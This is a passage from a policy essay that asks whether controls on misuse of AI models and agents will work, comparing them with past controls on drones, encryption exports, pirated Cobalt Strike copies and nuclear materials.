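This makes an imperfect control less useful. Suppose a control stops 90 of 100 would-be hackers, each of whom could have attacked one organisation by hand. If the other ten each use agents to attack 42 organisations, as the French-speaking activist did, there will be 420 attacks instead of the 100 that the whole group could have carried out by hand. However, a host can notice heavy use more easily, and someone running many agents on their own machines has to pay for the computing.

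Finally, a drone attack needs someone fairly near the target. Even the longest-range DJI models could fly only about 12 miles from the pilot, so police in the target's country had a chance to find the plotter, and American aircraft could bomb the Islamic State's workshops. Police can still catch hackers in countries that cooperate, but a hacker can work from a country that won't arrest them, so much of what limited drone attacks has no close equivalent for hacking.

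### Reasons to expect less misuse

Unlike a drone, which will carry whatever its owner attaches, an AI model can refuse a request. DJI's software could tell where a drone was, but not whether the pilot was filming a wedding or planning an attack. A request to an AI model often reveals something about its purpose, so safeguards on hosted models should let through less misuse than those on drones did. Open-weight models don't have this advantage.

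Armies at war also bought drones by the million, so export controls might have worked better if only cartels and insurgents had been buying them. But the war in Ukraine can't fully explain why controls on drones failed, because DJI's no-fly zones had already failed to stop the Islamic State's bombing in 2017.

Like drones, AI has large buyers whose demand makes the technology cheaper and easier to get, though most of AI's are ordinary businesses. So the lack of a comparable war is only a weak reason to expect controls on AI to work better than controls on drones.

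### Were drones chosen because their controls leaked?

People may overlook technologies whose controls worked because dramatic failures are more memorable. Suppose governments tried to control ten dual-use technologies and three of the controls failed. Someone who studied only one of those three would expect every control to fail, even though seven had worked.

The same bias can affect the evidence about drones. Investigators can photograph a Chinese motor in a drone's wreckage, but a group that gave up because it couldn't find motors leaves no drone to examine. Both problems make the drone record look worse than it should.

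Drones are still worth studying. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) uses a framework in which a dual-use technology is hardest to monitor when its civilian and military uses look alike and both sectors use it widely. Drones are widely used in both sectors. Hickey argues that the large models behind AI agents are too, and that the models' civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. Hickey is writing about states monitoring each other, but a company trying to work out what a customer is doing has much the same difficulty.

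Looking at precedents that turned out differently can reduce the bias. The table compares US export controls on encryption in the 1990s, the action against criminal copies of a security-testing tool called Cobalt Strike, and controls on nuclear materials. Several of the answers in the table are judgements.

| Test | Encryption | Criminal copies of Cobalt Strike | Nuclear materials |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
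| The misuser cannot do without it | No, foreign products would do | No, rival tools would do | Yes |
| Few suppliers control it | No | No, criminals share copies | Yes |
| Someone can tell harmful use from ordinary use | No | Mostly, since an unlicensed copy is a warning sign | Partly, through inspections |
| Someone can withdraw access | No | Partly, by taking down servers | Partly, by stopping further supplies |
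| Replacement time is long | No | Probably not | Yes, probably years |
| Effect on the drone-based forecast | Supports it | Weakens it slightly | Weakens it for scarce physical goods |

These cases are famous too, so they can't show how often controls fail. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research institute RAND, covers encryption and nuclear technology partly because influential people were already proposing them as models for AI. Hindsight may also have influenced the answers, because it is easy to judge nuclear controls generously when you know they mostly held. We can still use the cases to check whether the reasons drone controls leaked also explain other outcomes.

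### Encryption

In the 1970s American academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people who have never met exchange secret messages. The National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, worried that strong encryption would spread abroad. For roughly two decades the US government treated encryption products as munitions. Companies generally couldn't export the stronger ones unless they set aside a key that let authorised officials read the messages.

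Meanwhile, banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption. In a 1996 report, the National Academies concluded that the advantages of wider use outweighed the disadvantages. Court cases and legislation then weakened the controls, and the government largely dismantled them within a few years.

Vermeer thinks that the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but that motivated users got it anyway. Those users were probably the ones the government worried about most, so the controls reduced ordinary use more than dangerous use.

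They also did lasting damage to security, because developers complied by building standards with an option to use weak, "export-grade" encryption. This contributed to flaws that researchers found as late as 2023 in a radio standard used by public safety organisations. Limits on AI models that find software flaws could also weaken security if they left honest companies unable to find and fix flaws in their own software.

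Brundage and colleagues suggested in 2018 that governments might end up controlling AI much as they had controlled encryption, an approach they said "we should avoid" or at least take very cautiously. They noted that AI and encryption both run on general-purpose hardware, are immaterial, have many legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. These similarities suggest a close match, though they didn't say that encryption was a closer parallel than drones.

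The United States has mostly taken a different approach since then. It restricted exports of the chips used to train the best models, and in 2026 it decided against banning open-weight models. The similarity in hardware has also weakened, because the largest models need specialised chips.

The biggest change is that most people now use the best models without having a copy, although open-weight models are only months behind. Brundage and colleagues raised the possibility of such "central access" in 2018 and asked how long it could last as computing improved. They also predicted that people would copy a remote AI system by sending it inputs and studying its outputs, which is close to what distillation does.

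Encryption is therefore a better guide than drones to what happens after a developer releases a model's weights, and it suggests that controls at that stage will be only partly effective. It is a poor guide to hosted models, because exported encryption programs ran on the customer's own computer, while hosted models run on servers the developer controls.

### Cobalt Strike

Companies use Cobalt Strike to test their defences by simulating an attack. Criminals have used pirated copies since the mid-2010s. According to Britain's National Crime Agency, they needed little skill or money to do so because the legal version comes with training guides and videos. In that respect, Cobalt Strike resembles an AI agent more than a drone does.

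In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Cobalt Strike's owner Fortra and a health-sector security group to disrupt the servers that criminals used to control infected computers. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) describes this as broader and more complex than the company's earlier operations. In one week of June 2024, police and companies in several countries acted against 690 instances of Cobalt Strike at 129 internet providers and took down 593 of those instances (86%).

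The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* reports that the number of unauthorised copies in use fell by 80% in two years. Fortra and its partners also took servers down faster, on average less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

Fortra has an interest in reporting success, and other figures are less impressive. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found that Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the control servers the company linked to security-testing tools in 2025, down from about two-thirds in 2024. Recorded Future attributes the fall partly to its own decision to track more tools, and says detections of Cobalt Strike fell only slightly. These figures don't disprove Fortra's claim, because they include legitimate users and start after much of the crackdown. They do show that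 Cobalt Strike remained common.

Some criminals may have switched to other tools. RedGuard's share of the servers rose from about 2% to 5%, and Supershell's from less than 0.5% to more than 2%. These changes are hard to interpret because the tracking also became wider, but criminals certainly had alternatives, including Metasploit, which is free and was already in second place.

The speed of takedowns matters only relative to how long it takes to replace a server. If a server lasts seven days and its owner needs one day to set up another, the owner is out of action one day in eight. There are no published figures for how long criminals took to replace their servers, but renting one is usually quick.

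Even so, the Cobalt Strike case suggests that investigators can do something about copied software. Nobody could recall the pirated copies, but criminals needed servers to use them, and investigators could find those servers. The same approach might work against some AI hacking tools. If researchers can find thousands of ARTEX consoles on the internet, they can report them to the hosting companies. Somebody would have to keep reporting them, and this would mostly stop careless users, because more careful ones would hide their consoles.

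### Nuclear materials

In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. According to Vermeer, dozens of countries have been capable of making or acquiring them, but only ten have done so, and South Africa later dismantled its arsenal.

The United States tried to keep its knowledge of nuclear weapons secret after 1945, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Later efforts to limit the spread of these weapons concentrated on what inspectors could monitor, such as weapons tests, delivery systems and the uranium or plutonium needed for a bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency began work in 1957, countries agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, and a group of nuclear suppliers began coordinating their export rules in 1974.

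Nuclear controls had a big advantage over controls on drone parts, because a bomb-maker can't replace enriched uranium with something from a hobby shop. They still failed in some cases, and North Korea went on to test nuclear weapons. Sharing civilian nuclear technology probably also sped up the spread of weapons, though it helped build the system of controls.

The controls deserve only part of the credit, because many countries that could have built a bomb chose not to. Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, notes that security guarantees helped reassure these countries. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* points out that governments adopted the controls states would agree to, which weren't always the most reliable. A criminal who wants to use an AI agent has no comparable reason to accept a deal.

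The example of nuclear materials is therefore a reason to be more optimistic about controls on large supplies of AI chips, and perhaps on synthetic DNA, than the drone record alone would justify. But chips are a weaker bottleneck than uranium, because someone who wants to misuse AI can download a model that somebody else trained, while every new bomb needs its own nuclear material.
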